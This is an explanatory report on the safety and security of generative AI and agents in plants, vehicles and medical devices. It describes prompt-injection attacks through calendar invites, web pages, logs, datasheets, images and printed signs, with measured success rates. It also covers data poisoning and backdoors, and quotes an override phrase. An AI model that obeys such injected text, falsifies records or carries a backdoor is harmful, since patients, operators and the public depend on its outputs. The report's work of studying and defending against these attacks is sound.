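# Security and safety assurance of generative and agentic AI in embedded systems, critical infrastructure and medical devices

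## What does it mean to build generative AI or AI agents into a device or a plant?

In engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety or security. Engineers have assured pacemakers, brakes and power stations for decades, using methods developed for machines whose behaviour was specified in advance. Manufacturers are now adding machine-learning models, large language models (LLMs) and AI agents to these machines, and the behaviour of these components is not specified in that way.

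An embedded system is a computer built into a device to do a fixed job, such as running an insulin pump or controlling brakes. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, as opposed to office IT. Much of OT relies on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves, motors and switches. Software counts as medical device software if its maker intends it to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients, whether it runs inside a scanner or on an ordinary hospital server.

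### Safe and secure are different things

Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), makes a similar distinction.

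A system can be secure without being safe, or the reverse. If a pump fills a tank with a corrosive liquid, an overflow would burn anyone standing nearby, while an empty tank would only stop production. The pump's controller might admit only authorised staff and encrypt every message, but if the level sensor sticks at half full, the pump will still run until the tank spills. A controller with no password would be insecure, but the system would still be safe from spills if a float switch at the top of the tank cut power to the motor whatever the controller commanded. An intruder could then halt production for a week but could not make the tank overflow.

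The float switch works because the pump has a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm. The pump's safe state is "off", but a ventilator or an aircraft in flight has no safe state that simple.

### One pump, four controllers

The oldest form of the pump runs on fixed rules. A PLC receives the level reading, starts the motor below 40 percent and stops it above 80. An engineer can write every case on a sheet of paper and check it. The PLC acts by itself and in the same way each time.

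Adding a predictive machine-learning model increases the number of inputs: vibration, motor current and bearing temperature, with months of history for each. A training procedure fits the model to records of pumps that failed and pumps that did not, so nobody writes the rule that connects the inputs. The output is still narrow, perhaps a single number for the chance that the bearing fails within 30 days, and a technician decides what to do about it. CISA and its partners work through a similar fictional case, in which a generator's owner wants 30 days' warning of a breakdown. They identify a modest risk, which is that staff replace equipment too early.

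A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or program code. Its input is whatever the operator types, such as "why did the pump trip last night?", together with the alarm log, the manual and perhaps the notes from the last shift. Its output is a paragraph that might recommend raising the stop level to 85 percent, and the operator decides whether to act on it. Engineers cannot list every possible answer in advance, and any answer may contain a plausible falsehood, known as a hallucination.

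The agent version starts from the goal of keeping the tank supplied and running the motor when electricity is cheap. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that most agents share, in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a tool, updates its memory and begins again. Our pump's agent would read the tank level and the electricity tariff, change the stop level, check the result and perhaps change it again, without needing anyone to approve each step. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate over the rounds and that some actions have effects no later round can undo. A model that answers once and stops does not raise these concerns in the same form.

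Engineering standards define reliability as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified time. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) apply that definition to all four kinds of system, but the required function differs for each. The fixed-rule pump must operate predictably, and it usually fails through wear or software bugs. A predictive model must stay accurate, but it can drift, meaning that it loses accuracy as the data it meets departs from its training data. A generative model must produce content that is true and fit for its purpose. An agent must plan soundly in changing surroundings. Each kind of system can also fail in the ways the simpler ones do, so the owner of an agent still has to worry about hallucination, drift and wear.

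Real products mix the four designs. Huq and Reyes's *Agentic Edge AI*, a study from the security company Trend Micro, describes devices in which a small language model breaks a goal into tasks and passes them to specialised programs. Ordinary control loops still drive the motors, and a cloud service may help with the heavier analysis. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the four designs controls the motor most directly than to ask whether the device "contains AI".

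### Where AI sits in a plant

Plant engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe how far equipment is from the physical process. Its levels run from the field devices that interact directly with the process up to the company's business networks. CISA and its partners describe what AI does, or could soon do, at each level.

| Purdue level | What is there | AI established or in prospect |
|---|---|---|
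| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that predictive models learn from |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained predictive models in some newer controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
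| 3: site supervision | Production management systems and archives of process data | Maintenance forecasts, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business systems | Company IT | LLMs and agents for office and engineering workflows; analysis of combined plant and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models therefore run at the lower levels and language models at the top, often on data that staff have exported from the plant. This separation gives some protection, because a mistake at level 4, unlike one at level 1, normally has to pass through a person or another system before it moves a valve. The agencies want to keep the separation for safety decisions, which they think LLMs almost certainly should not make.

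Products announced since December 2025 make it harder to say whether AI is built into a plant. Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) introduces the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside TIA Portal, the company's software for programming industrial controllers. The agent writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices. Siemens says more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it, and TIA Portal has over 600,000 users, according to RTTNews' *Siemens Unveils Autonomous AI Engineering Agent*. An engineer uses the agent at a desk, but the code it writes runs at level 1. Once loaded, that code is a fixed-rule program that a colleague can read line by line, though people may not read it as closely as code they wrote themselves.

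In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for Ovation, its automation platform for power and water plants, and Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* gave their launch as autumn 2026. One agent can identify why a steam turbine's start-up sequence has stalled and recommend a correction. Another ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive together. Emerson calls them agents, but they monitor and recommend while the control-room operators keep command. In the pump example, they are closer to the third version than to the fourth, and a buyer who relies on the name alone could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

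### How much is already in use

Saving money is part of the appeal. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings at two US power companies, including $20 million from optimising dispatch, the choice of which power stations run and when. Language models for operators of the wider grid are at an earlier stage of development. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes trials by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services in the laboratory's operations centre, away from the live grid. Because language models hallucinate, the partners are testing tools that combine learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows.

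Vehicle deployments are larger, but the AI controls less. GM (2026), the US carmaker, announced in April that it would bring Google's Gemini assistant to cars from model year 2022 onwards, with about 4 million eligible in the United States. The assistant can adjust the cabin temperature and the radio but otherwise works much as it does on a phone, according to 4troxoi's *Η General Motors θα λανσάρει νέο σύστημα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report of an interview with a GM manager. GM also planned to launch its own assistant later in 2026, with greater access to the vehicle's data.

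The best count is of medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of those that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives 1,614 entries as of the 4 September 2026 update, 76 percent of them in radiology. The FDA authorised 331 in 2025, the most in any year, according to MedTech Dive. It authorised another 86 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). A typical device on the list takes in a scan and returns a measurement, an outline or an alert for a clinician to review.

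The list shows which devices manufacturers may sell, but not whether those devices help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device on the list up to December 2025. Only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

Hardly any of these devices use the kind of generative AI that the FDA is now focused on. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found over 100 devices that used AI to generate data, none of which used an LLM. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device using that kind of AI.

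The line between generative and other devices is not always clear. In an earlier paper, the FDA counted a device as generative when generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products that turns readings into wellness recommendations. The company judged that the feature needed no submission before sale. Yet Innolitics lists a May 2026 clearance for Dexcom's Stelo sensor that added "AI-generated glucose insights". Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* also includes two Aidoc triage tools from early 2026 among the devices that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products, even though a triage tool delivers an alert rather than long-form text.

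### Four properties that upset older assumptions

Generative models and agents differ from earlier components in four ways that bear on assurance. Few products have all four at full strength.

Generative AI can respond differently to the same prompt because LLM developers usually build in randomness. This conflicts with the usual assumption in engineering tests that a system will behave the same way after it passes. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but the range of possible inputs remains open-ended and a small change in wording may still change the answer, so tests cover only a sample of a very large range of behaviour. The law firm Mintz, summarising the FDA's discussion paper in *FDA In Flux* (2026), reports the agency's concern that exhaustive testing of inputs and outputs may not be practical for devices that use generative AI.

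LLMs also lack a firm boundary between instructions and data. A PLC processes a level reading of 72 as a number, which cannot become a command unless the software has a flaw. An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the pump manual and a contractor's note as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize some parts of that stream, but this learned tendency does not reliably stop a model from following instructions in the other parts. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting a model to obey text in its input as if its operator had written it.

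The third difference is as much commercial as technical, because few makers of pumps or scanners train their own language models. They build on a foundation model from an outside supplier. MedTech Dive notes that neither the device maker nor the FDA may be able to tell how that model works. CISA and its partners worry that an opaque product in a plant may contain functions that open outside connections or alter engineering workflows. Manufacturers have bought chips and operating systems from others for decades, but the supplier of a foundation model cannot give them anything comparable to a chip supplier's specification of what the chip will do.

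The last property is authority to act. A conventional controller also has this authority and may open and close a valve thousands of times a day, but its engineers fixed its set of actions in advance. An agent chooses its own sequence of steps and can use outside tools to carry them out. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Authority also makes the other three properties more consequential. For example, if the model can change the stop level, an injected sentence that would otherwise only have spoiled a summary can cause it to do so.

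### Five tests of where failure matters most

Whether these properties are dangerous depends on the consequences. A car assistant with variable output does no harm when it picks the wrong radio station. Five tests help to identify the serious cases.

The FDA's discussion paper uses two axes: severity, meaning the harm that follows if someone relies on a wrong output, and the device's independence. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* illustrates the second axis by contrasting a score for future heart risk, which leaves the decision to others, with a function that directs a patient to seek emergency care.

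Whether a person can step in depends on how fast the system acts. A technician has weeks to question a forecast that a bearing will fail, but no supervisor reviews each cycle of an autonomous vehicle's control loops, which take less than a tenth of a second, according to Huq and Reyes.

Errors also differ in whether they can be reversed. A planner can correct a wrong maintenance date the next morning, but nobody can remove an injected dose from a patient.

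Ease of detection is a separate test, because even an error that a planner could undo in a minute keeps doing harm until someone notices it. A flooded floor is easy to notice. By contrast, Lin and Zhang give the example of a memory fault in the processors behind an MRI scanner, which distorts the image analysis and leads to wrong diagnoses while the scanner appears to be working.

Older equipment prepares engineers least for the test of how many people are exposed at once. A tired technician misjudges one pump, but a flawed model can cause errors in every pump that runs it on the same day. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly independent systems fail together. If GM's assistant developed a fault, it could appear in millions of cars within hours of an update, but few people would be harmed because the assistant controls the heating and the radio. The same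 fault in brake software would reach just as many cars and could harm far more people.

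## How can an attacker steer the model through what it reads, sees or hears?

An attacker can change what a device does without breaking into it if the device contains a model that responds to whatever its camera, microphone or inbox receives. Conventional security controls who can log in and which software runs, and checks that messages weren't altered in transit. A printed sign or a sentence in a maintenance log can change the model's output without violating any of these controls.

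### Small changes that flip an answer

The older form of the attack targets classifiers, predictive models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier's answer changes, although a person would see no relevant difference. If a classifier f labels an image x correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε but makes f(x + δ) a different label.

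Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight, sums the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. If the weights average about 0.001 in size, and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Hardly anyone would notice a 1 percent change in brightness, but it would turn a score of 8 into −2, and the classifier would no longer report the pedestrian. Real classifiers are more complex, but near any given image they behave enough like a simple sum for the method to work.

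Very fine changes to an image often fail outside the computer because printing, distance and lighting disturb them, as Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues point out in *CHAI* (2025). Researchers responded with coarser patterns. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) trace this work to the adversarial patches of Brown and colleagues in 2017 and the altered stop signs of Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, which reliably fooled image classifiers. The damage is still limited by the classifier's list of answers, so an attacker can make a stop sign pass for some other sign but cannot use it to give the car an instruction such as "turn left".

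Models that learn from pictures and text together are open to a simpler attack that requires only a pen and no mathematics. Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label on an object and found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, classified the object as whatever was written on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes this experiment and cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26 percent on average.

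### From a calendar entry to an open window

Prompt injection changes what the model does next, unlike a false label, which changes what the model takes an object to be. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker gives the model the instruction directly, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants it in a web page, document, email or tool response that the model will read later. Indirect injection matters more for devices because the attacker needs no access to the device.

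Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant on their own accounts and appliances. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains an instruction. Depending on the settings, the calendar adds the invitation automatically. When the victim later asks the assistant about the week's events, it fetches their titles and adds them to its context, the text from which the model computes its next words.

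The owner's request and the attacker's title are now part of the same sequence of text. Developers can put a marker between them, but the marker is also text, and the malicious titles imitated one by appearing to close the list of events and open a block of instructions. Database software avoids the equivalent problem by receiving a customer's name through a separate channel that it never treats as a command, but an LLM has no such channel.

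Google had built in some separation. Only a central model could start the specialised agents for the calendar, the home and so on, and each agent's working text was not shared with the others. But the calendar agent had to report its result to the central model, and that result included the title. The instruction told the central model to wait until the owner said something like "thank you", so it acted a turn later, in reply to the owner. It then sent the home agent a correctly formatted call to open the windows or, in other runs, to start the boiler or switch on the lights, and the home automation carried out the call as designed.

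Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios in a product on sale, which shows that the attack was possible, but they did not report success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that the instruction takes effect only if the assistant happens to retrieve the poisoned event. After the researchers informed Google in February 2025, the company added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injected text.

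The same sequence can make an agent switch on a pump. In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet (2025) connected an agent to a mock-up of a plant's supervisory control system and asked it to summarise a web page that contained invisible text. All six models tested, from a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop to GPT-5, switched the pump on, although the tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. GPT-5 took noticeably more effort to manipulate, and the blog gives one working page per model but no success rate. In an earlier demonstration, *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, veganmosfet (2025) hid the instruction in an emailed PDF. The assistant had a confirmation step, but in the scenario the engineer had grown tired of it and clicked "always accept".

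### Hidden text in medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often added instructions mislead models reading medical images. It tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. Each model described every image with and without an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. The instruction was placed in the prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it, sometimes in letters too small or faint for a person to notice.

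| Model | Lesions missed normally | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These were general-purpose models, not medical products. They are now old, and their error rates even without an attack would rule them out for reading scans. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested four somewhat newer models on 100 video clips covering eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left behind. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 80 percent of the time on clean video and 50 percent when false text stayed on screen throughout. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65 to 24 percent.

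False text could make the models report bleeding that was absent or miss bleeding that was present. Text asserting that there was bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on ten clips without any blood from 70 percent to 3 percent. The text did not have to look suspicious. On clips with real bleeding, a false message styled like the endoscope's own device information cut o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80 percent to 50 percent, as much as an undisguised overlay did. When Zhang and colleagues had the models assess colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict, the errors already appeared in those intermediate answers. A surgeon who checked the model's explanation would therefore often find false observations that supported the false conclusion.

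Anyone able to write on a scan could also alter the scan itself, but writing on it is easier. Painting out a tumour convincingly takes skill and fresh work for each patient, while the same sentence can be used on any image. Hospitals also receive many images from outside practices, sometimes on unprotected discs, which Clusmann and colleagues identify as a way in for attackers.

### Signs that redirect robots, drones and cars

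An attacker does not need even that access if the model's camera views a public place, where the attacker can put up a sign. Burbano and colleagues tested such signs on models that choose a drone's emergency landing site, drive a car or pick out a vehicle for a drone to follow. A program searched for the wording and colours most likely to work. On images not used in that search, the signs succeeded against GPT-4o 71 percent of the time for landing, 82 percent for driving and 91 percent for tracking.

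They then printed the signs and tested them with a small robotic car. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly commanded the car to proceed in 4 percent of the test photographs. This rose to 88 percent with a sign on the obstacle and 93 percent with a sign beside it. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17 percent without a sign to 54 percent with one on the obstacle and 42 percent with one beside it. GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason why moving forward was safe.

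Plain notes succeed less often. Samarakoon and colleagues laid 20 different paper notes, one at a time, on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Across 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 29 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 percent against Qwen3-VL-32B. The models planned from photographs, and the arm did not move. Gemini's rate rose from 21 percent when the operator's command only named the right basket to 41 percent when it stated the whole sorting rule.

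Blanking out all text in the image stopped every one of these attacks, but it also leaves the robot unable to read labels or warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a GPT-4o agent controlling a real arm was told to put a toy rabbit in a box and ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In a second trial, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". A useful robot has to follow some of the writing it encounters and ignore the rest, and it cannot distinguish the two by the format of the writing.

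An attacker can also steer the model through sound. Samarakoon and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues embedded instructions in images and audio and got them past defences that inspect only text. A car's voice assistant could be exposed to instructions hidden in a radio broadcast, because it picks up the radio as well as the driver.

### Datasheets, manuals and logs

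Most industrial language models read documents, many of them written by outsiders. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn invented but realistic datasheets, chemical safety sheets, maintenance notes, supplier bids, inspection reports and shipping lists into structured records. Attacks that injected text into these documents succeeded in 65 percent of 3,000 trials. They succeeded in 84 to 90 percent of trials on three small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 56 percent on GPT-4o and 11 percent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

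The average hides the result that matters most for safety, which is how often the models recorded false facts. Claude Sonnet never followed an instruction to override its task, but it wrote a false fact into the record in 45 percent of the trials that attempted this. GPT-4o did so in every such trial. For the maintenance records, falsification succeeded 97 percent of the time across the five models. Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like ordinary work, because the text only states that a value is wrong and gives another. Real suppliers routinely issue such corrections.

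Logs are even easier to contaminate, because software often copies user input into its error messages. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud-computing logs, then asked eight models to investigate faults and gave them tools to make repairs. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86 percent of 160 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Commands that cited an invented company procedure worked where cruder ones failed. Even without an attack, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44 percent of trials with harmless logs, some of which only described repairs that staff had already completed.

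These were office-style cloud systems, but the same problem arises when a model reads a plant's alarm log and maintenance notes. Security staff also face it when they use assistants to read security logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested such assistants and found that the old "ignore previous instructions" attack no longer works on current models. This agrees with the datasheet results, which also suggest that training has largely dealt with obvious attacks and that those that still succeed are written to look like information.

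### What became of the defences

Filters that scan incoming text for injections are the easiest defence to buy. Shah tested three of them on 32 commands planted in a log. Microsoft's filter and an open-source classifier each caught one, and Google's filter caught none. All three detected the same commands outside the log, so the surrounding timestamps and error codes were enough to hide them.

Developers can also change the prompt. One method, spotlighting, marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data and not obey it. Another, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against a fixed list of attacks, both reduced the success rate to as little as 1 percent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) then tested both against an adaptive attacker, a program that revises its text after each failure, and the rate rose above 95 percent for each. This result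 is the main reason to distrust a low success rate from a fixed test, which uses attacks devised before the defence existed.

A second model can check the first, but it reads the same poisoned input. Clusmann and colleagues tried a supervising model and a prompt that appealed to ethical conduct. Neither helped three of the four models they tested, but the ethical prompt cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65 to 28 percent.

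Developers can train the model itself to resist these attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google, 2025) explains that a model trained on hand-written attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones, so Google generated a much wider variety by machine and trained on those. Training has made models much more resistant, as the figures for newer models below show, but some attacks still succeed.

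Ordinary program code around the model has worked better as a defense. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting a secret against an adaptive attacker. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A simple program that checked each response for the secret before release let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This depended on knowing exactly what to look for. With a pump, there is no secret string to search for, but a program can check whether a requested stop level is within a permitted range.

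Separating privileges means that the part of the system that reads outside text cannot also act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example that an attacker cannot hijack an agent into sending email if the agent has no means of sending it. For industrial systems, veganmosfet recommends removing every tool that writes to the control system and also disabling writing in the control system itself. Telling the model not to act is a weaker protection. When Shah instructed the models only to report, most stopped executing planted commands altogether, but Llama still executed them in 30 percent of trials.

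When a system must act on untrusted text, a typed interface limits what an attacker can pass to the rest of the system. The component that reads the text may pass on only a value of a declared type, such as a number from 0 to 100 or one of four alarm codes, and separate software rejects anything else. This blocks injected sentences but still lets wrong values through. If a forged supplier notice gives a maximum fill level of 95 percent when the true figure is 80, the interface accepts 95, and only a second source or a fixed limit would expose the error. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that many useful tasks require an agent to take direction from what it finds, so tighter security tends to reduce usefulness or require more time or computing.

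### How much better are newer models?

Much of the evidence above comes from models that their makers have since replaced, so it may not apply to current products. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-written attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that attacks developed on open models transfer poorly to the leading commercial ones.

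Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the problem had gone away. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user's task and the last tool response contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the model makes a specific tool call, unrelated to the task, with the right details. Sixteen cooperating AI agents wrote the text, saw how each attempt scored and shared notes. Together they made up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

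| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 1% | 1% |

The improvement from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon is large, but it depends on the attacker. These results come from attackers that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the attackers ran on the weaker Flash models, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. The stronger attackers were better at making the unwanted call look like a step that the user's task required.

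The test was harsher than everyday use because the team switched off Gemini's usual filters and the requested actions were mostly harmless, so a model's reluctance to do damage gave no protection. In a separate comparison with Google's filters on, a weaker attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts each. For embedded systems, the lower rows of the first column matter as much as Argon's, because a manufacturer that wants a model to run inside the device without a network connection will usually choose an open one, and often a small one. Such models have the worst records in both this test and the datasheet experiment.

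### Persistence, and what a device could tolerate

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, each independently of the others, the chance that 300 in a row fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 95 percent. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, that chance is still 26 percent. A test in which no attack succeeds may not rule out such rates. By Shah's calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 0 in 160 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3 percent.

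Real attempts are not independent, and the Gemini 4 Argon results show that the formula can underestimate an attacker's success. Argon resisted in 87 percent of scenarios after 150 attempts, which corresponds to a constant attack success rate of about 0.09 percent per attempt. At that rate, it should have resisted in 74 percent of scenarios after 320 attempts, but it resisted in only 66 percent, probably because the attackers learned as they went. An attacker who keeps sending the same failed text, or who cannot see how the device responded, would do worse than the formula predicts.

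The acceptable attack success rate depends on the consequences. If R is the yearly chance of harm that the owner accepts, N is the number of attempts expected in a year, and q is the chance that any remaining protection fails when needed, then for small probabilities the success rate per attempt must stay below R / (N × q). For example, the owner of the pump that fills a tank with corrosive liquid might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack causing a spill and expect 300 attempts. If only the model prevents the spill, q is 1 and the model may fail about once in 3 million attempts. If an independent float switch would cut the power 999 times out of 1,000, q is 0.001 and the model may fail about once in 3,000 attempts.

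Argon's rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 is about 3,000 times too high for the unprotected pump and three times too high for the protected one. The inputs are invented and the test was deliberately severe, so the gap for the protected pump might close once the filters are back on, but the gap for the unprotected pump is too wide for that. By the same reasoning, a 1 percent rate would be acceptable in an assistant that can only change the radio station, and might be in one that drafts maintenance notes if someone checks the figures against the original.

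The formula also treats each device separately, which is wrong for a fleet. A sign that works on one car will probably work on others that run the same model, and an attacker can search for such a sign in private on their own car.

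## How can a model be corrupted in its training data, software or hardware?

If an attacker alters a model, or the software or chips that run it, the effect stays with the device. Prompt injection and adversarial examples leave the model unchanged, so their effect ends when someone removes the input that carries them, such as a sign or an email.

### Poison and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting material in training or reference data so that a model later behaves wrongly. For example, a model forecasts bearing failures in our pump. Someone with access to its training records could relabel every failure of one make of bearing as healthy, and the model would then miss future failures of that make. An engineer who tested the model on that make would probably notice.

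A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. To plant one, the attacker might insert the same odd sequence of readings into a few hundred failure records and label those records healthy. The model then learns to associate "healthy" with that sequence, which ordinary test data never contains. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes *BadCLM*, which planted a backdoor in a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. The attack succeeded 90 percent of the time when the trigger was present, and the model remained accurate on clean records.

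That attacker had to alter the hospital's training set. LLMs learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can write. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied how this could affect medical advice. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in the Pile, a widely used training collection, with false claims about vaccines. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the 2,000 articles containing these claims cost $5 to generate and that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent. Its headline calls the whole model "compromised", which is too strong for an increase of that size.

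More worryingly, the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, reports that checking a model's statements against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9 percent of the malicious content. The researchers simulated the attack by putting the articles into the training data themselves, so they did not have to get them past an AI company's filters.

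### Why 250 documents can be enough

The Alber study described the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, which makes large models look safer. At the same percentage, an attacker would need 200,000 poisoned articles to corrupt a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger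 appeared in its input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned ones. Poisoned fine-tuning data matters more to most device makers than poisoned web data. A pump manufacturer that fine-tunes a model on its service records may have only a few thousand of them, some written by contractors.

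However, gibberish is a mild failure that is easy to notice. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

### From a web comment to an agent's command

Two papers from 2026 take up what that experiment left open. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of sampled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

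0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting. The team posted nothing on live sites and used the filters of one open dataset, so the odds of getting a document into a particular company's training data could be quite different.

Poisoned data that enters a training set may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap to 2.6 points. The gap shrank most in the larger models.

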